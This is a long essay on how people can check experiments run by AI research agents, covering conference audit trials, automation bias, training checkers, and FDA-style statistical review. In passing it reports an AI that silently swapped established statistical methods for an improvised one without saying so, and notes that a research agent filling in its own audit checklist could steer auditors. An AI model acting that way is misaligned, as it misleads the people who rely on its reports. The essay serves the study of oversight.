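Several machine learning conferences tried AI-assisted checks on real papers in 2026. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how one of them, STAI-X, had agents examine the code behind 36 accepted papers before publication. Authors first completed a checklist for each table and figure, giving the command that produced it, the expected running time and anything outsiders could not reproduce. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results, and a second agent reviewed its findings. People decided which problems to raise with the authors.

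They raised 20 issues across ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of those came from one submission. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every issue. In six cases, however, the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, not that it reproduced the result.

Whether the code ran was a poor guide to whether the authors needed to do anything. Of the 85 checks that failed to produce output, the agents judged that 68 gave no reason to contact the authors. Three of the 48 successful runs did give a reason to contact them, because their output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

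The authors' own statements affected what the agents found. To measure this, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents asked for action in 58% of their assessments with the completed checklists and 72% with the blank ones. Many of the requests they dropped when given the completed checklists were probably reasonable to drop, since an author may have a good reason not to release private medical data, for example. Sometimes a completed checklist led to an extra request because authors had promised a script that wasn't there.

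But a checklist could also lead agents to miss a fault. One checklist had an instruction to build a table from saved results, and all three agents given it built the table and looked no further. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data, and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

An author could exploit this. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant that assessed authors' checklists for NeurIPS. Rewriting the checklist explanations led to more favourable assessments, even though the papers had not changed. A research agent that fills in a checklist for its own experiment could have the same effect without anyone intending it. A simple precaution is to run the audit with and without the checklist and look into any differences.

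The reviewers also caught mistakes by the audit agent. It reported one calculation as missing because it had not found it in the script the authors had named, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the code. The agents were also inconsistent, asking for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results in three identical audits. Nobody independently searched the papers for faults the process had missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

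A much larger effort covered papers from ICML, another leading machine learning conference. In 19 days, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge assessed their 6,816 reports and found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Only 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced fully. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

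Some of the faults were real and hard to spot, including a flawed theorem and a loss function that differed between the paper and the code. In another paper, the meaningless tokens used to pad texts to equal length had distorted the evaluation. Other accusations were wrong. The organisers withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

The scale of the effort is also a poor guide to how thorough each check was. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. One report in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, by JIghomena, was about a benchmark for recommending AI agents, but its experiment ran a small model on five mathematics problems. JIghomena labelled the experiment "toy-scale" but expected to earn five points for it.

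A group called SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, took a more expensive approach to the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. It completed 105 reproductions, and only eight confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). A full reproduction cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers would each have cost more than $100,000. Many attempts failed because files were missing or the code would not run, so a low confirmation rate doesn't mean that a paper's claims are false. The cost helps explain why a $20 credit was rarely enough to determine whether a paper's claims held.

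### When people rely on the machine

AI help can also make people worse at checking through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement and search less for contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the test wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise offered some protection, but they still misclassified more than half of the X-rays that came with a wrong suggestion.

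A related problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A checker who starts from a machine's list of faults may examine only the places on the list. Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by having 29 professional developers review programs, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. With the AI review, the developers concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

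Suppose a model finds 70% of the faults in an experiment and a person working alone finds 25%. If their misses are independent, together they will find 77.5% of the faults (1 − 0.30 × 0.75). If the person only checks the model's list, the total can't exceed 70%, and it will be lower if they wrongly dismiss any real faults.

Seeing earlier comments doesn't always narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini and colleagues had 85 developers review code and showed some of them another reviewer's comment about one bug. A comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't usually look for made developers more likely to find another bug of that kind and no less likely to find different ones. A single comment may work as a hint, unlike a full review, which makes the job look finished.

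### False alarms and rare errors

False alarms take time away from real faults, and people who see many of them learn to ignore warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often sensible, but doctors who routinely dismiss alerts can easily dismiss one that matters. People who check AI-run experiments could face the same problem. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested would raise about 27 false alarms on 90 sound projects, and if each took half an hour to dismiss, they would take more than 13 hours in total.

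Warnings are much less of a burden if people can check them quickly. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system compare 100 papers with their code. A second pass tried to refute each objection before anyone saw it. The system reported 609 discrepancies and identified the relevant places in the paper and code for each. About half came with a small program that tested the objection. Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of the findings and rated only 1.7% as wrong and another 8.3% as trivial. These researchers may have been subject to automation bias, since they saw the system's argument before forming a view. The study also doesn't show how many faults the system missed.

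A low error rate causes a different problem, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to judge unclear cases as normal.

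If checking experiments works the same way, better research agents will make their human checkers less vigilant. If the share of faulty experiments fell from 10% to 1%, and checkers missed faults at the rates in the tool-search study, the number of faulty experiments that got through would fall from 16 to three per 1,000. If the checkers stayed as alert as before, it would fall to 1.6. But searching an image differs from reading code, and nobody seems to have measured this effect in people who check experiments.

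As a partial remedy, airport screening software adds fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. This makes threats seem more common and shows which screeners miss them. A laboratory could plant errors in its agents' reports for the same reasons, as long as someone keeps a list of the errors and removes them afterwards.

### Who should look first?

One defence against automation bias and anchoring is for people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

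That drawback may be acceptable in research, where a checker can often settle a disagreement by running a test. If the checker of the X-ray experiment suspects that patients appear in both the training and test sets, and the audit agent reports no leakage, the checker can compare the patient ID numbers in a few minutes. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI often has no such test.

People can also work mainly by reviewing the errors an AI reports and rejecting the false ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs in code as the critic did alone, but reported fewer bugs that weren't there. This approach suits a checker with little time, but it may miss errors that the AI overlooked and the person might have found by looking independently.

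A laboratory could combine the two approaches. The checker would spend the first 20 minutes reading the paper and run record, noting what looks wrong and what they would test. Meanwhile, the audit agent would check every claim without seeing those notes or the research agent's own account of what to check. The checker would then go through both lists and settle as many objections as possible by running tests. No one seems to have compared this order of work with others for checking agent-run experiments. A trial could use the design of the DiscoveryAgent study, but it would need far more than eight people, a group in which the audit agent works alone, and a count of false alarms.

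## Learning to judge experiments without running them

Most of the people who check agents' experiments today learned to do research before agents could do it for them. The worry about their successors rests on three claims:

1. Judging an experiment takes knowledge that people gain by running experiments.
2. Agents now do the running.
3. New researchers won't gain that knowledge in any other way.

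If all three are true, the next generation of researchers will be worse at judging experiments than this one. Agents already run a growing share of experiments, so the argument mostly depends on how much people learn by running them and whether anything else can teach the same thing.

### What people learn by doing

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words, and called this tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defined it more narrowly for science, as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions.

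Collins's best-known example is a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Journals had published the design, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one. Another group built what looked like an exact copy, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

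In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains how someone could follow a correct circuit diagram and still build a laser that didn't work. The diagram didn't show that the length of the wire to the top electrode mattered. Someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

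In an essay published by Boston University in 2026, a biostatistician describes a similar gap in checking AI's work. The biostatistician used AI to build software that extracts statistics from published papers, then found missing results and wrong statistics that the AI's own checks had missed. The AI had also replaced established methods with one it had improvised from a web search, without mentioning it. Having been lead statistician on more than 30 heart studies, the biostatistician could spot these faults but couldn't properly review the software engineering. Neither could the biostatistician's colleagues, so they spot-checked the output instead of the code. This is one person's account, and it shows the value of training in a subject more than that of running experiments by hand.

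Collins's later work suggests that people can learn to judge a field without practising it. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins and a physicist then each answered seven technical questions in writing, and seven of the nine other physicists who read the answers couldn't tell which were Collins's. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes a harder test, in which Collins also did well. In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins describes a related experiment in which colour-blind people answered questions about colour as convincingly as people who could see it, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about it.

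A new researcher could therefore learn a good deal from experienced colleagues. But Collins had followed gravitational-wave research since 1972, and it is easier to learn through conversation how to answer questions about a field than how to find a fault in a run record. The physicists Collins learned from also did the experiments themselves. Beginners can't learn this knowledge from their colleagues in a laboratory where nobody has run an experiment.

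### When experience improves judgement

Running experiments doesn't automatically improve judgement either. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, Kahneman studying experts' mistakes and Klein their successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that reliable intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to indicate what is happening, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those signs through practice and good feedback.

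Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They then learned from the test whether they had been right.

By contrast, an early 20th-century doctor often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. The feedback was prompt and seemed to confirm every hunch. Kahneman and Klein call this a "wicked" environment, where people learn the wrong lesson from experience.

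Machine learning researchers get quick feedback on some errors but not on others. A crash is obvious at once, so people who write a lot of code get good at fixing crashes, but they may never notice a silent bug. Someone who runs 500 experiments, 50 of which have silent bugs that nobody finds, will remember all 500 as examples of what a sound result looks like. The bug in DeepSpeed probably led people who used the library to train reasoning models to expect a lower score from the standard method than it could achieve.

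Collins found the same difference between fields. A working laser of the kind British laboratories were copying could make a wall smoke, so nobody needed to argue about whether it worked. Physicists did disagree about whether early gravitational-wave detectors worked, and an experiment on a new training method is more like those detectors.

People also learn statistics poorly from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which experts on research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes by intuition and got them wrong. The study recommended calculating sample sizes instead. Likewise, even a researcher who has trained a thousand models shouldn't judge by eye whether a three-point gap is due to chance.

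Running experiments teaches people only part of the judgement that checking requires. They learn how code fails and which details a paper leaves out, but they learn much less about faults that nobody points out to them, which are the ones a checker most needs to find.

### Losing a skill and never forming it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described two ways automation can leave people unable to check it. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only watches the machine may be inexperienced again by the time they have to take over. They usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected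 to have the same skills.

Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, but someone who never formed it would have to learn it for the first time, so studies of one problem are weak evidence about the other.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths on the screen but used it in only some examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4%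 of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not a randomised trial, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

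A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two studies used different software and slightly different measures, but the Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the software, but afterwards their detection rate was not clearly higher or lower than before.

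One study even found that beginners who trained with AI later did better unaided than those who trained without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six new doctors on their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other three. But with so few doctors, the AI-trained three may have been better regardless of their training. Even if each of them had beaten every other doctor, a two-sided rank test on the six would give a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

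All these doctors still held the camera and looked for themselves. The new doctors had each performed at least 500 colonoscopies during training. The software pointed things out while the doctors worked, whereas a research agent does the whole job and sends a report. These studies therefore provide little evidence about a beginner who never does the work.

### What programmers learned with AI help

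*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of programmers that comes closer to that situation. The 52 participants used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

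The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. AI did not make the group significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to checking an experiment. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them themselves.

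Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so experience did not seem to protect people from scoring lower with AI when the skill was new to them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

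| How they used the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
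| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who relied on AI to find their errors learned the least and took the longest. If that result holds up, trainees who want to learn checking shouldn't begin by asking an audit agent what is wrong. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who learned more may have been more able or more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show what anyone remembered a month later.

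Larger studies in other subjects suggest that the design of the AI tool matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. In another trial, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, mostly among people who asked it to explain concepts.

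So beginners can learn with AI, but they can also finish the task without learning much. A research agent makes it easier to finish without learning, because a person can get a complete paper without asking a single question.

### Practice on planted errors

The most direct substitute for experience is practice on a collection of experiments with known faults. A trainee reads a run record, writes down what they think is wrong, and immediately finds out whether they were right. This gives better feedback on silent bugs than ordinary research does.

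Airports train security screeners this way. Screeners practise on X-ray images of bags, some of which contain guns, knives or bombs at awkward angles or behind other objects, and find out whether each answer was right. They also get feedback at work, where software adds fake weapons to the images of real bags. A screener who raises the alarm learns that the threat was artificial, and one who lets the bag through learns what they missed. Supervisors can use the results to see which threats each person needs to practise.

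Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A laboratory that plants errors in its agents' reports could reduce this problem by revealing each one as soon as the checker has answered, so that nobody blames the agent for it or builds on a false result.

A single training course is unlikely to be enough. Schroter and colleagues' trial at the *BMJ* randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. The next paper they reviewed contained nine major errors, of which trained reviewers found about three and untrained reviewers about two. Six months later the difference had disappeared. Airport screeners, by contrast, see artificial threats for as long as they do the job.

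The feedback also needs to be specific. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which those who received direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. A combination of the two did best. If a trainee misses the duplicate patients in the X-ray experiment, it would be better to show them two images of the same patient, one from the training set and one from the test set, and ask what check would have found the duplicates. A prompt like "Think about the data split" may not help much.

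People can only plant errors they have thought of, and no amount of feedback removes this limitation. Bainbridge warned that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare operators for unknown ones, and recommended teaching general strategies. A course could leave one kind of fault, such as a badly tuned baseline, out of the exercises and put it in the final test. The course should also include sound experiments, or trainees will learn to expect a fault every time and raise false alarms.

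### Learning from real experiments

Trainees can practice on any experiment by predicting its result. Before opening the report, they write down the baseline score and starting loss they expect, and the probability that the new method wins. The probability forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives the new method an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it wins and 0.64 if it loses. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

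Predicting an experiment's result before reading it takes almost no effort, and an unexpected result gives the trainee a reason to look for a fault. But the prediction is graded against the reported result, which may itself be wrong. A trainee who sees many experiments with data leakage will learn to predict inflated scores and will grow more confident as the reported results confirm those predictions. At least some of the experiments need to be ones that somebody has already checked thoroughly.

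Reproducing a published paper gives trainees a known number to aim for and shows them what the paper left out. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in research on civil wars this way. A trainee who can't match a published score has to work out whether the fault is in their own code or in the paper, which is good practice for checking an agent. Much of the benefit disappears if an agent does the reproduction and the trainee only reads the outcome. Large papers are too expensive to reproduce, so most trainees would need small ones.

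**Reading run records with an expert** is the closest equivalent of visiting a laboratory with a working laser. Asking the expert for general advice may not reveal much. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses at first couldn't explain how they recognised infections. Researchers then asked them about particular babies and identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. The findings became a training programme for new nurses. A laboratory could ask its best checkers to go through the logs of specific faults they had caught, line by line, and explain what they noticed first, so that others can study some of their tacit knowledge.

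Researchers may still need a limited period of hands-on work. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She doubted that people would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Without using AI, a new researcher could write the code that splits the data, trains a few small models and evaluates them, and fix the errors alone. The trial with the Trio library suggests that fixing errors is the part most worth keeping.

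Nobody seems to know how much practice without AI is enough. Machine learning has no equivalent of the 500 supervised colonoscopies that new doctors in Orzeszko and colleagues' study had to complete. A rule against AI may also be hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings.

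### Could agents make beginners better judges?

Agents might solve the problem they create by producing experiments for beginners to practise on. A doctoral student who runs two experiments a week will have run about 400 after four years. An agent can produce that many small ones in days, plant a different fault in each, and record what the faults are. Beginners could see rare faults many times in their first month, when earlier researchers might have waited years to see one. Kahneman and Klein note that fire commanders built their judgement from "both real and virtual experience", so learners don't need to have run every experiment they learn from.

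A trial of 968 people that Fan describes offers some support for this view. Participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. An exercise with planted errors would also have people do the work and an AI give the feedback.

But seeing more experiments won't help without that feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found that experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges performed poorly. These professionals see many cases but seldom learn clearly whether they were right. Beginners also may not use AI in the ways that teach them most. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, in which almost half the students gave an instruction and took the output. The analysis didn't measure what they learned.

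A randomised trial could settle much of this. New researchers would spend the same number of hours over several months running small experiments by hand, reading agents' experiments with immediate feedback on planted errors, or directing agents as they normally would. Some months after training, they would all check unfamiliar run records, with and without an audit agent. The records would include sound experiments, natural errors and types of fault nobody had practised on. The trial would measure false alarms as well as detections.

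The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a difference of 10 points between two groups would be worth knowing about. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs about:

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 15/10)² ≈ 35 people

If the group that practised on planted errors did as well as the group that ran its own experiments, including on unfamiliar faults, new researchers could safely let agents run most of their experiments. If the first group did well only on the kinds of fault it had practised on, researchers would be learning something from hands-on work that they hadn't learned from the exercises.

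## Independent statistical review of drug trials as a model

Drug regulators have long had to judge experiments that they didn't run. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays for the trials and analyses the results, and it may earn billions of dollars if they look good. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore employs statisticians who reanalyse the company's data before the agency decides whether to approve the drug. Someone who receives a finished experiment from an AI agent has a similar problem, so the FDA's procedure is a natural model.

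### How the FDA checks a trial

Checking starts before the trial. The company, known as the sponsor, writes a protocol specifying who will take part, which treatments they will get and what the researchers will measure. A statistical analysis plan sets out how they will compare the groups. It names a primary endpoint, the measure used to judge whether the trial has succeeded, so that nobody can pick the best-looking measure afterwards. FDA statisticians often comment on these plans.

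The sponsor can still change the plan while nobody running the trial knows which patients are getting which drug. For example, the CLASS study tested whether the painkiller celecoxib (sold as Celebrex) caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems than two older painkillers. *Medical Officer Review* (Witter, 2000), the FDA's medical assessment of the study, lists eight dated changes the sponsor made while the treatment assignments were hidden. These included dropping a comparison drug, reducing the number of patients and clarifying what counted as bleeding.

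After the trial, the sponsor submits the data on every patient in standard formats, along with the programs that produced the main results. One format holds the data as the researchers collected it, and another holds the versions they prepared for analysis. This lets a reviewer trace a number in the report back to individual patients. FDA analysts have still run into difficulties, and *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews* (Sun, 2023) gives sponsors tips based on them.

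The agency first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then typically has ten months to make a decision, or six for priority drugs, according to *From Toplines to Triumph*, a guide from Cytel, which provides statistical services for trials.

The reviewers rerun the sponsor's analyses and then vary them. They might change which patients they include, look at a subgroup or define the endpoint differently. The archived FDA handbook page *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?* explains that a medical reviewer whose result differs from the sponsor's will probably ask the statistician to reanalyse the data.

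Reviewers can also go back to the original records to check details, such as dates, that can decide whether a case counts. For some CLASS patients, Witter compared the sponsor's summary with the form the trial doctors had filled in. According to the summary, one woman on celecoxib showed signs of bleeding after two days of treatment. The form recorded that she first noticed them on day nine, but someone had typed in that they were believed to have begun the day after treatment started. The main analysis excluded her case.

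The statistician then writes a review, using a template that FDA's *MAPP 4000.8* requires. The agency can refuse to approve the drug, and the sponsor can't sell it without approval, so sponsors have a strong reason to hand over their data.

### Data monitoring committees

Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. The sponsor and the treating doctors don't see these interim results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is causing harm or if the answer is already clear.

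In a later safety trial of celecoxib (Nissen, 2016), an independent committee reviewed the unblinded data, while a separate executive committee supervised the trial. Members of the executive committee agreed not to take money from any maker of this type of painkiller until the trial ended. The drug's manufacturer helped design the trial.

A monitoring committee protects patients and keeps early results from people who might act on them. It doesn't replace the FDA's review of the final analysis. Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, as making multiple comparisons does, so trial plans usually set stricter thresholds for stopping early.

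An agent-run experiment rarely has patients to protect, but it could adopt the same separation. A person or program outside the agent's control would hold the test scores and tell the agent only whether to continue.

### Celecoxib: six months of results from a longer trial

In September 2000 the medical journal *JAMA* published the results of the CLASS trial. *Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*, by Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, reported that over six months, ulcers with symptoms or complications occurred at an annual rate of 2.08% on celecoxib and 3.54% on the older anti-inflammatory drugs (p = 0.02). For complications alone, such as bleeding, the annual rates were 0.76% and 1.45% (p = 0.09).

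The FDA had the protocols and the full data, which were less favourable to celecoxib than the published paper was. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared them with the paper. CLASS consisted of two trials that lasted up to 15 and 12 months. The primary endpoint was complications alone, and the sponsor had planned to claim an advantage only if celecoxib beat the two older drugs combined and each of them separately. Almost all the complications in the second half of the trials occurred in patients on celecoxib. The researchers had these results when they submitted the paper, but they did not mention them in it or tell *JAMA* about them.

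The sponsor argued that six months was a medically meaningful period. It also said that patients at high risk of ulcers had dropped out of the comparison groups faster, which made the older drugs look safer later. Jüni and colleagues found this unconvincing because dropouts had risen gradually, with no jump after six months.

Witter concluded that celecoxib was not statistically superior on the primary endpoint at any point in the trial, although the trends favoured it. On the broader measure that included other ulcers, it was superior to ibuprofen but never to diclofenac, the other older drug.

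This doesn't prove that celecoxib was no safer. The sponsor had stopped the trials when complications became rarer than expected, and only 36 counted in the analysis. If the celecoxib and comparison groups were the same size and the drugs equally safe, each group would have about 18, with a standard deviation of:

√(36 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3

A significant advantage would have required 11 or fewer complications on celecoxib and 25 or more on the older drugs. The study could therefore reliably detect a benefit only if celecoxib cut complications by well over half. The FDA's reviewers could see what the paper had left out, but they couldn't make up for having too few complications by reanalyzing the data.

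The review also couldn't correct what doctors believed. The *Washington Post* reported the discrepancy in August 2001, eleven months after the paper appeared. By mid-2002, according to Jüni and colleagues, buyers had ordered about 30,000 reprints and 169 articles had cited the study. Most of the 58 doctors at a workshop in December 2001 had not realised that the study was seriously biased. Celecoxib's sales rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001, although nobody knows how much of the increase was due to the paper. The FDA decides what a drug's label can claim, but it can't make a journal correct an article or doctors read a review.

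### Aducanumab: approval over the statisticians' objections

The second case concerns the FDA's own decision on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen tested in two large trials. One trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, and the other did not. Biogen attributed the difference to patients in the unsuccessful trial receiving less of the effective dose, but it chose the analysis behind this explanation after seeing the results.

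Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, doubted even the successful trial. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that Massie suggested the apparent benefit might come partly from an unusually fast decline in the placebo group. Side effects could also have revealed which patients were getting the drug and influenced how people judged their symptoms. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that Massie told the agency's outside advisers in November 2020 that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" of an effect and called for another trial. Ten advisers voted that the successful trial could not serve as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

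The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. In a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) explains that the agency switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, which aducanumab did reduce. Dunn acknowledges that the committee had not directly discussed this route. The head of the FDA's biostatistics office had opposed approval of any kind, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*.

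Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that some advisers had also complained that the agency was too close to Biogen. Documents released by House Oversight Committee Democrats show that the agency and the company began a "collaborative workstream" in July 2019, and the attendance list for its first meeting includes both Dunn and Massie. This close contact evidently didn't stop Massie from objecting, but it may have made the agency's decision harder to trust.

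Accelerated approval requires a further trial to confirm the benefit. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, citing its finances, and said it would end its trials that May, according to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020, later updated). The question Massie raised therefore never got a clear answer.

Both disputes were about a change of endpoint. The CLASS paper emphasised a broader measure over a shorter period, and the FDA switched from patients' symptoms to plaque. In each case, independent reviewers could compare the new claim with a written plan or an earlier standard. They could show that the evidence was weak, but someone else decided what to do with it.

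### Europe's more limited access to data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied much more on the sponsor's own analyses. According to the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies submit summaries or lists of patient data as PDF files, which are hard to analyse. Regulators can request the underlying data but don't routinely receive it in a usable form.

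The EMA began a pilot in 2022 in which companies could volunteer patient-level data. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, the agency's interim report, covers the first five applications. In a survey, 83% of respondents saw some benefit to the assessment, such as fewer questions for the company. The report also found a need for more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in modelling how drugs act in the body. The survey measured participants' opinions, not the number of errors they found, so it is weak evidence that access to the data led to better decisions. The agency has since extended the pilot indefinitely.

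Having more data doesn't guarantee that a regulator will make a stricter decision. The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, and six months later the European Medicines Agency's drug committee recommended refusing it.

### What the review costs

The FDA's drug statisticians are a small group. In 2020 their office had nearly 250 staff, including analysts and support staff, according to Amstat News (2020). The year before, the office reviewed more than 350 applications and advised on more than 2,500 study protocols, or about one and a half applications and ten protocols per staff member.

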